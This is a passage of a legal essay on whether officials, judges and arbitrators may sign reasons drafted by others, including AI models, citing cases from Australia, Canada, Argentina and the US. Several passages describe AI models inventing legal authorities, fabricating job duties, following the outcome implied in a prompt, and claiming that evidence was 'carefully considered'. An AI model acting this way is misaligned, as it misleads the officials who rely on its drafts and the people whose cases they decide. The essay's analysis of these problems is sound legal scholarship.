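Most ghostwriting for officials never comes before an appeal court. Judges in many countries have law clerks, usually recent graduates, who research cases and often write first drafts. McLachlin listed paragraphs borrowed from "a helpful law clerk", acknowledged or not, among the ordinary materials of a judgment.

Ministers depend on other people's drafts even more. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory, arguing that an official had made the order and no minister had considered it. The English Court of Appeal rejected the challenge because ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person. A responsible official may therefore act in the minister's name, and the minister answers to Parliament for the result. English law treats the official's decision as the minister's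 own, not as a delegated decision (one handed to another person or to a machine). If an official has considered the company's objections, someone whom the law identifies with the minister has considered them.

Some American agencies pay contractors to help write their rules. Dooling and Potter warn in *Regulatory Body Shops* that this creates conflicts of interest, threatens the quality of an agency's reasoning and can erode its ability to make rules, though they accept that some agencies lack the staff to manage without contractors.

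Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, takes the argument further in *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025). She argues that officials who have a duty to reason can breach it by signing a text that somebody else wrote, because writing and thinking are so closely connected. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that when they try to set down the reasons for the result they favour, they discover that the reasons do not hold. Someone who receives a finished draft may never notice that its reasons fail.

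In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling adds that editing does not solve the problem, because a busy editor tends to accept the draft's framing. She does not expect cabinet secretaries to write their own rules, because a rule is the product of the whole agency and a draft by its staff is the agency's own work. But she thinks an agency is not allowed to use a draft from outside, whether by lobbyists, contractors or an AI system, for the reasons it must give. She also found, to her surprise, that American regulators have a stronger legal duty than judges to put their reasons in writing, which suggests that agencies should not rely too heavily on *Anderson*.

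Her ban on editing seems too strict as a general rule. The judge in *Anderson* edited a draft by a lawyer with every incentive to slant it, and the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the result was his own considered view. But he had written his memorandum first, so he had something of his own to compare the draft with. Her distinction between staff and outsiders is more persuasive, and it holds even if staff are no more loyal than contractors. When a civil servant drafts for a minister who barely reads the text, at least one person in the department has worked through the problem, but possibly nobody has if the civil servant signed off a model's draft without much thought.

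### Rules drafted by Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's model Gemini, based on the department's records and interviews with six of its staff. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, among other things. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter told more than a hundred employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations.

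The presenter typed a topic from the audience into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and justifies a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. According to notes of a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than twenty minutes and that the department did not need even a very good rule: "We want good enough." An employee briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. The department did not answer ProPublica's questions, and two of the administration's technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort.

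In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency had proposed a more drastic plan to use AI to help abolish half of all federal regulations. Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan allowed twelve minutes for a person to review each proposal. They think a rule made this way would be open to challenge even if its text were adequate. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency make a rule only after considering what the public has submitted. An agency must also explain the assumptions and limits of any mathematical model it relies on, and by the same logic an agency that relies on a language model would have to explain how it chose the model, what it asked and how it checked the answers.

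They concede that agencies may never work so carelessly. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, says that people supervise the AI it uses to sort public comments. Still, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports a warning from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions that agencies take with AI.

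### Is a model like a clerk?

Officials who defend the use of models often compare them to clerks. They argue that a judge may sign a clerk's draft, and that the draft becomes the judge's own because the judge reads it, checks it and agrees with it. Since a judge or official can do the same with a model's draft, they conclude that signing it should be equally acceptable.

Hardly anyone disputes that judges may sign drafts written by their clerks, but reading and checking the draft may not be all that makes this acceptable. Judges also rely on being able to question the clerk, on the clerk being accountable to them and having worked from the file, and on the clerk's mistakes usually being easy to recognize. If these facts help make the practice acceptable, a draft written by an AI model needs more checking than a clerk's, or a different kind.

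A judge can ask a clerk why the draft ignores the second witness, and the clerk can remember. An official who asks a model the same question will get a fluent answer, but the model may generate it much as it generated the draft, with no record of why it left the witness out. It may also change its answer as soon as she objects. Unlike a clerk, though, a model can redo the work with no memory of its first attempt. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests asking the same question several times, in slightly different words, to see whether the answers vary.

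A clerk who invents a case will probably lose their job and perhaps their career. That risk makes clerks careful, which is one reason judges can trust them. A clerk can also refuse to write something dishonest, or resign over it. A model has no career to lose, and the company that supplies it owes nothing to the claimant whose appeal the official is dismissing. The official is no less responsible when a model writes the draft, but she has lost one reason for checking it less closely.

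Clerks and models both work from papers, but a clerk can usually tell when something is missing. A clerk who reads "see attached letter" and finds no letter will look for it. A model has only its training and what the user has supplied, and it cannot look for the letter unless someone has given it access to the rest of the file. Ascher and Lewis add that models may handle very long documents badly, which matters for rules that drew thousands of pages of comments.

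Errors in a clerk's draft often come with clumsy wording, a hedge or a gap. The likely errors in a barrister's draft all favour the client, so the judge knows where to look. Ascher points out that models sound confident whether or not they are right, and that polished prose encourages readers to defer to it. Their slant also depends on the prompt, and reviewers cannot allow for it without knowing the prompt, so he recommends showing them the prompts along with the draft. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, on Administrative Law Matters, describes a Quebec case in which a judge set aside an arbitrator's award whose only authorities were plausible-sounding inventions of this kind.

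Pasquale rejects the analogy more fundamentally. He argues that clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, whereas a model only predicts words, and that a legal opinion should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case. He adds that the comparison may not matter, because some legal doctrines require the decision-maker to engage personally with the parties' submissions, whoever or whatever else has worked on them.

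The copying cases are awkward for Pasquale's claim about experience. The barrister whose text became the judgment in the Crinions' case had no duty to feel for them and was paid to defeat them, yet the judgment stood because the judge himself had considered both sides. Evidently, a drafter's lack of feeling does not invalidate a judgment if the person who signs it has considered the case. Ascher's essay is mainly a guide to sensible use, but it contains the best reply to Pasquale. He notes that senior officials have always had to delegate to fallible subordinates and that none of the risks is entirely new. He says agencies should treat models as diligent juniors whose work somebody must really review, generate no more text than their staff have time to evaluate, and not use a model where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether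 a rule is consistent with one named judgment, but not easily whether it is consistent with every relevant judgment.

This reply works only if the review takes place, and in that case the reply mostly agrees with Pasquale's point about the decision-maker's own engagement. It also implies a limit on the time a model can save. If an agency has to read the comments to check a summary of them, it saves little time, and Ascher himself doubts whether comment review passes his test.

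### What the signer would have to know

How much must someone know about a text before approving it makes it theirs? The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has an old answer to a similar question. If an agent acts without authority, the principal may approve the act afterwards, and the approval binds the principal as if the agent had had authority all along. Lawyers call this ratification, and it came up in the Crinions' own dispute. According to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, somebody had forged a signature on the document that allowed the son to trade for his father, and the broker argued that the father had later ratified what the son did.

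Ratification normally binds a principal only if they knew the material facts. In *Lewis v Read* (1845), a landlord received money from the sale of sheep that his bailiffs had no right to seize. An English court held that taking the money did not make him liable for the seizure unless he knew what they had done or chose to take the risk without asking.

The material facts are those about the act, so someone who ratifies a contract has to know its terms but not what the agent was thinking. By analogy, an official who signs a model's draft need not understand how the model works, any more than a judge needs to understand a clerk's psychology. She does need to know what the draft asserts, whether the file supports it, and what in the file counts against it. She also needs to know what she or a colleague asked the model for and which documents it had. Suppose the man in the five cases sent a corrected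 doctor's note a week after the first, and nobody uploaded it. The draft will state that he has provided no evidence for the day of the interview, and an official who checks it against the same documents the model had will find nothing wrong.

The exception for people who knowingly take the risk applies less well here. It exists to settle who bears a loss, and it would be fair to hold an agency to a letter that its official signed without reading. But the agency also owes the man reasons for its decision, and the official does not provide them by being willing to take the blame for the letter.

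Case A is close to *Anderson*. The official decides the appeal on the basis of one date and notes this down, and the model expands her note as the lawyer expanded the judge's memorandum. Read strictly, Dooling's argument would rule out even this, because a machine writes the reasons. But Dooling worries that people who skip the writing will skip the thinking, and an appeal that depends on one date probably needs no more thinking than the note records. The official should still check the letter for anything the model has added, such as a sentence assuring the man that she has weighed his whole medical history. A few notes would not be enough for a pipeline safety rule. The model would have to supply most of the reasons, which would make the case much more like B.

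Case B resembles *Clifford v. Klein*, in which a judge in Maine announced the result and left someone else to find the grounds. He also signed the text, and presumably agreed with it, but the higher court did not uphold his ruling because the evidence was too complicated for anyone to work out his reasons from the outcome. Our official's file contains a note with the wrong date on it, so a court might well be more forgiving. She would also pass the ratification test if she checked the date and looked for a corrected note. That test is incomplete, however, because ratification can treat an act as authorised from the start, but it cannot make the date her reason for dismissing the appeal when she had decided to dismiss it before noticing the date.

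In case C the model also proposes the result, as a clerk does in a memorandum to a judge or a civil servant does in a submission to a minister. The official checks the dismissal and the reason against the file and agrees, so she has done roughly what Ascher asks. How much she knows depends on which documents she read. If she opened only the doctor's note, because the draft mentioned no other document, she has confirmed one date and would have missed a letter from the job centre agreeing to move the interview.

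## Considering the case for oneself

If the official in case C opens only the doctor's note and misses the job centre's letter, she has made an error before signing anything, and better wording would not correct it. Many legal systems require decision-makers to think about a case before they decide it, whether or not they must also give reasons. The Australian version, called active consideration, requires them to apply their own minds to the material before them. A related rule limits delegation. An official can break both rules even if the letter she sends is faultless.

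### What a minister has to read

In July 1994 Robert Tickner, Australia's minister for Aboriginal affairs, imposed a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, to protect an area of significance to Aboriginal people. The Chapman family, who were developing a marina on the island, challenged the ban in court. The statute allowed such a ban only after the minister had considered a report on the area and the public's written representations attached to it. About 400 representations reached his office in Canberra the day before he signed, while he was in or near Sydney. An adviser read them and told him that the report reflected them.

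In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia held that a minister had to personally consider the representations he received, not just a report that somebody else thought reflected them. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process" directed at that document. Some representations relied on photographs, which the minister could consider only by looking at them. The duty also covered two appendices in sealed envelopes marked as not to be read by men, which only his adviser, a woman, had opened. Black held that the urgency of the decision did not relax the duty. Staff could still sort the representations, group identical ones together and perhaps summarise some of them.

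Justice Burchett added that a minister may have help in finding out what the documents say, but may not simply rely on other people's assessment of their worth. Anyone using a language model can ask it to list a claimant's arguments or to assess them, and asking it to draft the decision involves both.

A later case depended on how long a minister had spent considering draft reasons. On the afternoon of 14 December 2016, a court set aside the immigration minister's cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from detention. The government linked both men to motorcycle gangs and wanted to cancel the visas again before it had to let them go. At about 7:40 that evening, the department emailed the minister's office two bundles totalling about 700 pages, each with draft reasons for cancelling. The minister signed one cancellation at 8:18 and the other at 8:25, and changed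 nothing in either draft.

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), judges of the Federal Court of Australia calculated that the Minister had at most 43 minutes to consider two cases, and held that this was too little. The draft reasons repeatedly stated that he had "considered", "noted" or "had regard to" something. The judges refused to treat these words as formulae. They held that each should report a state of mind he had actually formed, and that forming so many would have taken much longer. Even if he sincerely believed that he had considered everything, that did not settle the matter.

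A language model asked to draft a letter dismissing an appeal will probably write that the official has carefully considered the claimant's evidence, although it has no information about whether she has.

The judges did not set a minimum time for considering a case. They said that an applicant needs clear evidence that a minister failed to consider a case, and that courts should not make such a finding lightly. In a later visa case, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a challenge to a decision on which the minister had spent about an hour.

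Australia's highest court, the High Court, has since taken a more lenient view of summaries in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). The case concerned an American who had lost his visa after going to prison for drug offences and asked the minister to restore it. The file ran to 213 pages, including his handwritten plea and letters from his partner and children. The minister read only his department's 13-page summary and its 15-page draft of reasons for refusing, then signed at the "sign here" stickers.

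The High Court unanimously held, contrary to two lower courts, that the minister did not have to read what the man himself had written. Unless a statute requires more, a minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and fully covers the essential content. He may also adopt draft reasons if they give his actual reasons for the decision. The judges attributed the stricter result in *Tickner* to its statute, which expressly required the minister to consider the attached representations.

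McClure and Theodorakakos (2025), in *To Cut a Long Story Short*, argue that the High Court put efficiency ahead of justice. The man was trying to persuade the minister, and a bland summary lost the repetition, the vivid detail and the force of the handwriting. The High Court had called these features matters of elaboration. That may be right for a date or a diagnosis, but it is harder to accept when the minister is deciding whether to show mercy.

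The ruling also relies on the law treating a department's knowledge, and its mistakes, as the minister's own. Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, points out that this assumes an expert and independent public service, and she worries that officials have become too eager to please. The same worry applies to an AI model that tends to follow whatever outcome is implied in the prompt. Even so, a model's summary could meet the High Court's test if it were accurate and complete. If it left out a material fact that the minister had to consider, his ignorance of that fact would not make the decision valid, however attentively he had read the rest.

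### Who may decide

An American counterpart to these cases is *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on conversations with his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that, if this was true, they had not received the full hearing the statute required. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Hughes wrote. Under this rule, an examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it, but whoever made the decision had to consider it. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court disapproved of the way lawyers had questioned the Secretary about how he studied the record, which made the 1936 rule much harder to enforce.

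The person who decides need not be the person the statute names. A minister can formally delegate a power if the statute allows it, and under the wartime case *Carltona*, an official can act in the minister's name without formal delegation. In both situations a human being still has to consider the case. Neither arrangement obviously extends to a language model. *Carltona* depends on a minister who chooses suitable officials and answers to Parliament for them, and statutory powers to delegate usually refer to people. Legislatures can also authorise automated decisions. Australia's Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the results as the minister's own. Without such a provision, an official probably cannot lawfully leave the decision to a model.

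An authority can also give a decision away by letting others screen cases. In *Davis* (2023), the Australian immigration minister had a personal power to make a more favourable visa decision if he thought it in the public interest. He had told officials not to send him requests unless they showed unique or exceptional circumstances. According to the law firm HWL Ebsworth, the High Court again accepted that ministers may rely on their officials, but found an impermissible delegation because the officials had in effect been judging the public interest themselves. The same objection could apply to a benefits office that let a model choose which appeals a referee considers.

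Officials who decide personally can still err by binding themselves to a policy in advance, which English and Australian lawyers call fettering a discretion. An authority may adopt a policy and usually follow it, but it must stay willing to make exceptions. In *Khan* (1987), an Australian immigration case quoted in *Carrascalao*, the court required the official to consider the merits genuinely and "be ready in a proper case to depart from any applicable policy". Pasquale, drawing on a book by the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, suggests that people in Britain and Australia could use this rule to challenge officials who rely too heavily on software. American law has no equivalent doctrine.

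The argument would be hard to prove from numbers alone. An official who has accepted the last two hundred recommendations may have stopped asking herself whether she would ever reject one, or the recommendations may all have been good.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to Mr Pintarich, who owed about A$1.1 million, including some $300,000 in interest. According to *‘It is a bad look’*, the letter appeared to accept about $839,000 as settlement of the whole debt. Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes* explains that an officer had entered information into a computer-based template, which generated the letter with a deputy commissioner's name printed where a signature would go. The tax office later insisted that Pintarich still owed the interest.

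Two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sided with the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) reports that they accepted Pintarich's reading of the tax office's letter as the natural one, but held that the letter recorded no decision because nobody had gone through a mental process of reaching the conclusion it stated. Justice Kerr dissented, observing that complex decisions made without any human mental process, once inconceivable, were becoming ordinary. He doubted that the old definition of a decision suited them. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

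The majority's rule seems to protect people from decisions that no human has made, but in this case it hurt the taxpayer. If the official in case D signed, without reading it, a letter that allowed the man's appeal, her department might argue that nobody had decided anything and stop his benefit again. If the unread letter dismissed the appeal, the same rule would help him, because his appeal would still be waiting for a decision. But the rule may not apply to case D. The court found that nobody at the tax office had decided to waive the interest, whereas an official who knows she is signing a dismissal has at least chosen to dismiss.

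### Chinook and the visa officer

Canadian judges have repeatedly dealt with software that officials use when deciding applications. The immigration department uses Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to process large numbers of applications for visas and for study and work permits. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, explain that Chinook displays data from the department's main case system in a more convenient form and can help officers prepare reasons. The department says that Chinook does not use AI to make decisions and does not recommend decisions.

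In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit argued that AI had made the decision through Chinook. Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it. He added that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable, since the court looks at the record and the decision itself. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant complained that Chinook let officers generate notes faster than a traditional review would allow. He lost because he had no evidence that it had made the officer overlook anything important.

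Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes refusing a study permit consisted largely of stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. Justice Grammond said that stock phrases are not improper in themselves, but that the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts. He set the refusal aside because its reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi*, he held that the officer had not properly considered a student's detailed explanation of her plans. He did not find that Chinook had caused the failure, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of an application.

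Another student won in *Mehrara* (2024) because the officer had doubted the logic of her plans without addressing her evidence about them. Justice Battista again found no sufficient link between the software and the error, but he remarked that systematically deleting the material such software generates may not be best practice.

The judges' approach follows from *Vavilov*, under which a court starts from the reasons. It spares judges from investigating how the software works, and it suits applicants who can point to a gap in the reasons. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, notes that applicants must show how the technology affected their case and often cannot get the information to show it.

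This approach may become less effective as officers use language models. The officer in *Mehrara* lost because the reasons did not answer the student's evidence. A model given her application would have written a paragraph explaining why her work experience and business plans were unconvincing. The judge would then have had much less reason to suspect that the officer had not read her evidence.

Errors in AI-generated content can also reveal an officer's inattention, as they did in one refusal in February 2026. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was working at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence. The department replied that her job did not match the experience she claimed, and described her work as wiring and assembling control circuits, building robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. She had never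 done any of this work or claimed to have done it. In the letter, the department also disclosed that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application, and stated that an officer had verified the generated content.

The Toronto Star broke the story in March, and Powell (2026) retells it in *When AI gets it wrong*. Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have read that description and believed it matched his client. He requested a reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. A model may have invented the wrong duties, or they may have come from a mix-up between two files, a mistake officials made long before they had AI. Either way, whoever verified the description cannot have compared it carefully with her application. "Verified" deserves the same scepticism as "considered" in the minister's drafts in *Carrascalao*. In the same month, the department had published an AI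 strategy stating that officers make all refusals on the basis of their own review.

### How much attention is enough

Nevada's unemployment agency expected its AI tool to cut the time needed for an appeal ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale points out that these appeals involve ambiguous legal terms and judgment calls, and that the hearing transcript may contain errors. He asks whether the tool will improve on the referees' use of precedent or simply raise their measured productivity by giving them plausible rationales to sign.

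Five minutes with the draft may be less of a problem than it sounds, because the referee has already held the hearing. She has listened to the claimant, so she satisfies *Morgan* more literally than the Secretary of Agriculture was expected to. Some referees will have made up their minds by the end of the call, and the draft mainly saves them typing. But a referee who is still undecided cannot weigh an hour of testimony in five minutes, or check the transcript against her memory. She will mostly be reading the recommendation, and agreeing with it saves her further work.

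The law professor Adam Samaha defends some rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposed decision without examining it. In "Rubber Stamps", an article that Pasquale quotes, he argues that the practice is not always self-interested. It can be a way to get good enough decisions with a tolerable amount of time and effort, or a second-best response to overwork and awkward legal requirements. Suppose an experienced clerk decides 98 out of 100 simple claims correctly, and her manager, spending a minute on each, would introduce as many errors as he corrected. His checks would take a hundred minutes without improving the results. If a statute requires his signature anyway, he might do more good by signing them all and spending the time on difficult claims. Claimants might agree, since someone with no income may well prefer a quick ruling this week to a careful one in six months.

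Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every one of 700 pages, but insists that the minister must carefully consider the arguments that might decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the country needs more ministers, or Parliament must let more people decide. This would be more honest than having a minister sign decisions that everyone knows the minister has not considered. It would also cost money, and it would not help the people already waiting.

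Samaha's defence is strongest where the person signing knows how reliable the first decision was. A manager learns over the years which clerk to trust with which claims. An agency could test a model on thousands of old appeals and might come to know its error rate better than any clerk's. But an average error rate is a poor guide to an unusual appeal, such as one where the corrected doctor's note is in a different folder. Overwork also does not excuse every hurried decision. The judges in *Carrascalao* described the minister's time pressure as self-imposed, since the only reason for deciding that evening was to avoid releasing the men. They also considered what the men and their families stood to lose.

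Samaha briefly considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials think about what they sign, but has doubts about them. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people who call for them, such as judges, seldom run the agencies. Drafting software makes the checking easier. An agency could put a wrong date in one draft out of fifty and count how many referees noticed, much as researchers do in experiments on reviewers' attention. But an agency with a long backlog may not want to run such a test, and a court can rarely require one.

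### Cases C and D

The official in case D fails even the lenient Australian test. The minister in *McQueen* had at least read the summary, whereas the official has not found out what the man said, and no rule on delegation lets her leave his appeal to a model. Samaha might reply that the man has lost nothing if the model is nearly always right about doctors' notes. That would be a fair answer if the rules left her no choice. But if she had the power to overlook one missed interview, he has lost the chance that someone would consider using that power for him.

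Proving this would be difficult. The two men in *Carrascalao* had emails and text messages timed to the minute, some of which the government had produced under a court order. A drafting system may record when an official opened a letter and when she approved it. A gap of eight seconds would be strong evidence that she had not read it, but a gap of two minutes would show very little, since she could read a doctor's note and a short letter in that time.

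Case C is lawful in principle. Ministers routinely start from a recommendation, and neither *Tickner* nor *Morgan* requires anyone to form a view before seeing somebody else's. The official must still know what the man argued, and if the draft omits the job centre's letter, checking the date carefully will probably not save her decision. She must also be capable of disagreeing with the draft. McClure and Theodorakakos recount that the trial judge in *McQueen* noted that the minister had not asked for draft reasons supporting the opposite result. His staff would have needed hours to write them, but the official can get a model's best argument for allowing the appeal in seconds. If she reads it alongside the file and still wants to dismiss the appeal, she has weighed the alternative herself.

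## Whether courts judge the finished text or how it was made

The official in case D leaves behind a good letter and perhaps a log showing that she approved it after eight seconds. A court reviewing her decision can apply a text test, which looks only at the letter and whether its reasons are adequate, or a process test, which looks at how she produced the letter and whether she considered the appeal at all. Australian judges applied a process test when they worked out that a minister had spent at most 43 minutes on two visa cases. Canadian judges hearing complaints about the Chinook software mostly kept to the text.

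In Argentina, two courts have applied different tests to the same criminal judgment, and it survived only one of them.

### A line left in a conviction

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Patagonian province of Chubut, convicted a man of breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Much of the evidence came from nearby security cameras. The defence had challenged the validity of a police officer's analysis of the footage and of an expert report comparing the person and car in it with the accused and his car. The judge rejected both objections in point IV of the judgment. A line directly above that point read, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

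In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), three judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel were preparing to rule on the defence's arguments when they noticed a line in the trial judgment indicating that the judge had used generative AI. The defence had not mentioned it. On 15 October 2025 the appeal judges annulled the conviction of their own motion and ordered a new trial before another judge. Chubut lets judges use generative AI under a binding protocol, so using it was not in itself the fault. All three appeal judges were troubled that nobody could find out what the trial judge had used it for.

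Judge Martín Zacchino said the trial judge may have had the program tidy a draft he had written himself, or may have typed in the facts and let the program work out the legal answer. The word "re-edited" fits the first possibility better. But the trial judge had not disclosed which program he used or what he asked it, and the citations were missing. So although Zacchino accepted that the trial judge might have had reasons, he thought no one could now check where they came from or whether they were valid.

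Judge Hernán Dal Verme held that the state cannot use reasons of uncertain origin against a man it wants to imprison. He wondered whether the program had information about the accused's earlier convictions for property offences, which might have influenced its answer. He also checked the record of the oral verdict for the trial judge's explanation, but found only the trial judge's remark that he had dealt with the two objections.

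Judge Carina Estefanía relied on the constitutional right to a "natural judge", meaning a judge appointed by law before the events in question. She thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision to a program, which does not meet that definition. She also conceded that nobody would have known without the stray line.

The three judges could have criticised point IV without asking who wrote it. There the trial judge referred to the footage as if the prosecutors had played it at the trial, but Zacchino noted that they never had. The judge also wrote that he had treated both items as valid for assessing the evidence that led to his decision. Estefanía objected that a court should settle whether evidence is valid before weighing it. These are ordinary faults that an appeal court can correct in any judgment, and they would be just as serious if the judge had written every word himself.

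### The reasons belong to the judge who signs

The prosecutors took the case to the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed the ruling on 13 March 2026. In *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, five judges held that appeal courts can review whether a judge's stated reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent, but not the thinking behind them, which may include reading, conversations with colleagues and the use of software. Judges must give reasons that others can check, but do not have to list the tools they used.

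The judges based this partly on deliberative secrecy, the rule that bars the parties and other judges from inquiring into how a judge reached a decision. They thought that a judge who had to account for every piece of material he used or discarded would be less independent. A breach of the AI protocol is a breach of duty, but it does not by itself make a judgment void. Under the province's procedural code, a fault can void a judgment only if it has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or done concrete harm to a party. An appeal court's inability to reconstruct how a judge wrote his judgment shows neither. The chamber should have accepted that the reasons were the trial judge's own. The case went back to a new panel to decide the defence's original arguments, so the highest court did not settle whether the conviction was right.

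Its criticism of the chamber is largely convincing. The chamber established only that it could not rule out delegation by the trial judge, and no appeal court can rule that out for any judgment. On the chamber's reasoning, a conviction drafted by a clerk would also be void if nobody had kept a record of the judge's instructions, and few courts could meet that standard. Canadian law, as *Cojocaru* showed, presumes that the judge considered the case and requires the complaining party to produce evidence otherwise.

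But the highest court also said that human control over AI must be "real, critical and prior" to the judgment. It is hard to see what effect this requirement has if an appeal court must accept that the reasons belong to whoever signed them. The stray line is weak evidence of who decided the two objections, but quite strong evidence that the judge did not read the page carefully before signing, since a careful reader would have deleted it. The highest court did not discuss the difference between deciding the objections and checking the text.

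The Argentine lawyer Joaquín Giammalva Bonfigli observes in *Copiar y pegar* (2026) that the highest court demands critical control by the judge but leaves open how anyone could verify it. Discipline is one possible answer. The chamber had sent its file to the highest court, which also supervises the province's judges and could punish careless use of AI without making witnesses go through a second trial. Leaving the matter to discipline would be reasonable if the reasons turned out to be sound, but it would not help a convicted man whose objections no human had examined.

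### Invented authorities as evidence of who decided

In Quebec, a judge inferred from the text of an arbitrator's award that the arbitrator had not done his own work. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million from the public health authority for beds it had kept available without payment. Its agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the home gave notice almost three years after the authority's refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

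In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award. A Quebec court may not do this merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and the result here may well have been right. Sheehan himself rejected the care home's argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful, because the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar requirement in a building contract.

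The award failed on procedural grounds. A court may annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, and parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect him to make the decision himself. Sheehan required a significant breach, so a formal slip that could not have affected the outcome is not enough. If the breach is significant, the court weighs how serious it was, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration and how far it affected the award.

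The evidence of AI use came from the arbitrator's footnotes. To support his legal reasoning he had cited an article, three court judgments and another arbitrator's award, none of which existed. The reference numbers led to unrelated decisions. The health authority argued that the court could not conclude that he had used AI without hearing an expert. Sheehan answered that a civil case needs proof only on the balance of probabilities. Because the arbitrator had relied on no other authorities for his own reasoning, Sheehan thought it inevitable to conclude that he had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

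That inference may be too quick. The arbitrator had heard the parties for half a day on whether the notice was late. He could have decided that afternoon and only then asked a program for supporting law, as the official does in case B. Invented citations prove that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence of who decided the case.

Sheehan's second argument holds whichever version of events is true. Like Dooling, he treated writing the reasons as a safeguard in itself, and he quoted the province's Court of Appeal to the same effect. An arbitrator who had looked for the three judgments and not found them might have reconsidered the time limit.

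He did not hold that every award with a false reference must be set aside. The result could differ if an arbitrator had made only minimal use of AI, or had used it on a less important point. It could also differ in an ordinary appeal, or in a judicial review of whether a decision is reasonable, because a sound decision might then survive a breach of procedure. He left those situations for later cases.

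Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling forbids. Sara Blake, who wrote a textbook on Canadian administrative law, reads it strictly in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (2026). She says decision-makers must write their reasons themselves and may not hand the task to a party, a lawyer, the tribunal's staff or a program. On her reading, as on a strict reading of Dooling, even case A would be unlawful. On his blog Administrative Law Matters, Paul Daly, a law professor in Ottawa, interprets the ruling as an ordinary case of a person passing on a power entrusted to him.

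The judgment contains support for both readings. Sheehan wrote that the chosen arbitrator should draft the decision without delegating to third parties. In the next paragraph he allowed research assistants, clerks, help with translation and citations, and reference to notes prepared by the parties' lawyers, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting. Daly's reading fits that paragraph better. It also fits Sheehan's reason for distinguishing the Chinook cases, which the health authority had cited in its defence. The evidence in those cases showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

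### Secrecy as a shield and as a prohibition

Deliberative secrecy protected a judge in Chubut from questions about a chatbot, but Sheehan treated it as a reason not to use one. In Quebec an arbitrator must not discuss a case with outsiders once the hearing is over, so that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. Typing the file into a chatbot may breach that duty.

The Quebec version better explains what secrecy is for. If the point is to keep outside influences away from the person who decides, it would be odd to use the same rule to hide one. The Chubut judges worried instead that parties and senior judges might harass a judge by demanding to know how he reached every conclusion. That danger is real too, but it comes mainly from routine questioning, and a court can avoid it by asking only when something has visibly gone wrong.

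Daly thinks that invented sources, or other signs of AI on the face of a decision, may justify lifting the secrecy of deliberation. A court could then require the decision-maker to explain how they used the program and to hand over the prompts, so that it can see whether they made the decision at all. Existing Canadian law could already allow this. In *Tremblay* (1992), a case about a Quebec social benefits tribunal, the Supreme Court of Canada held that secrecy remains the rule for tribunals but that a court may lift it if a party has valid reasons to believe that the tribunal did not act fairly. The court added that tribunals cannot rely on secrecy to the same extent as judges.

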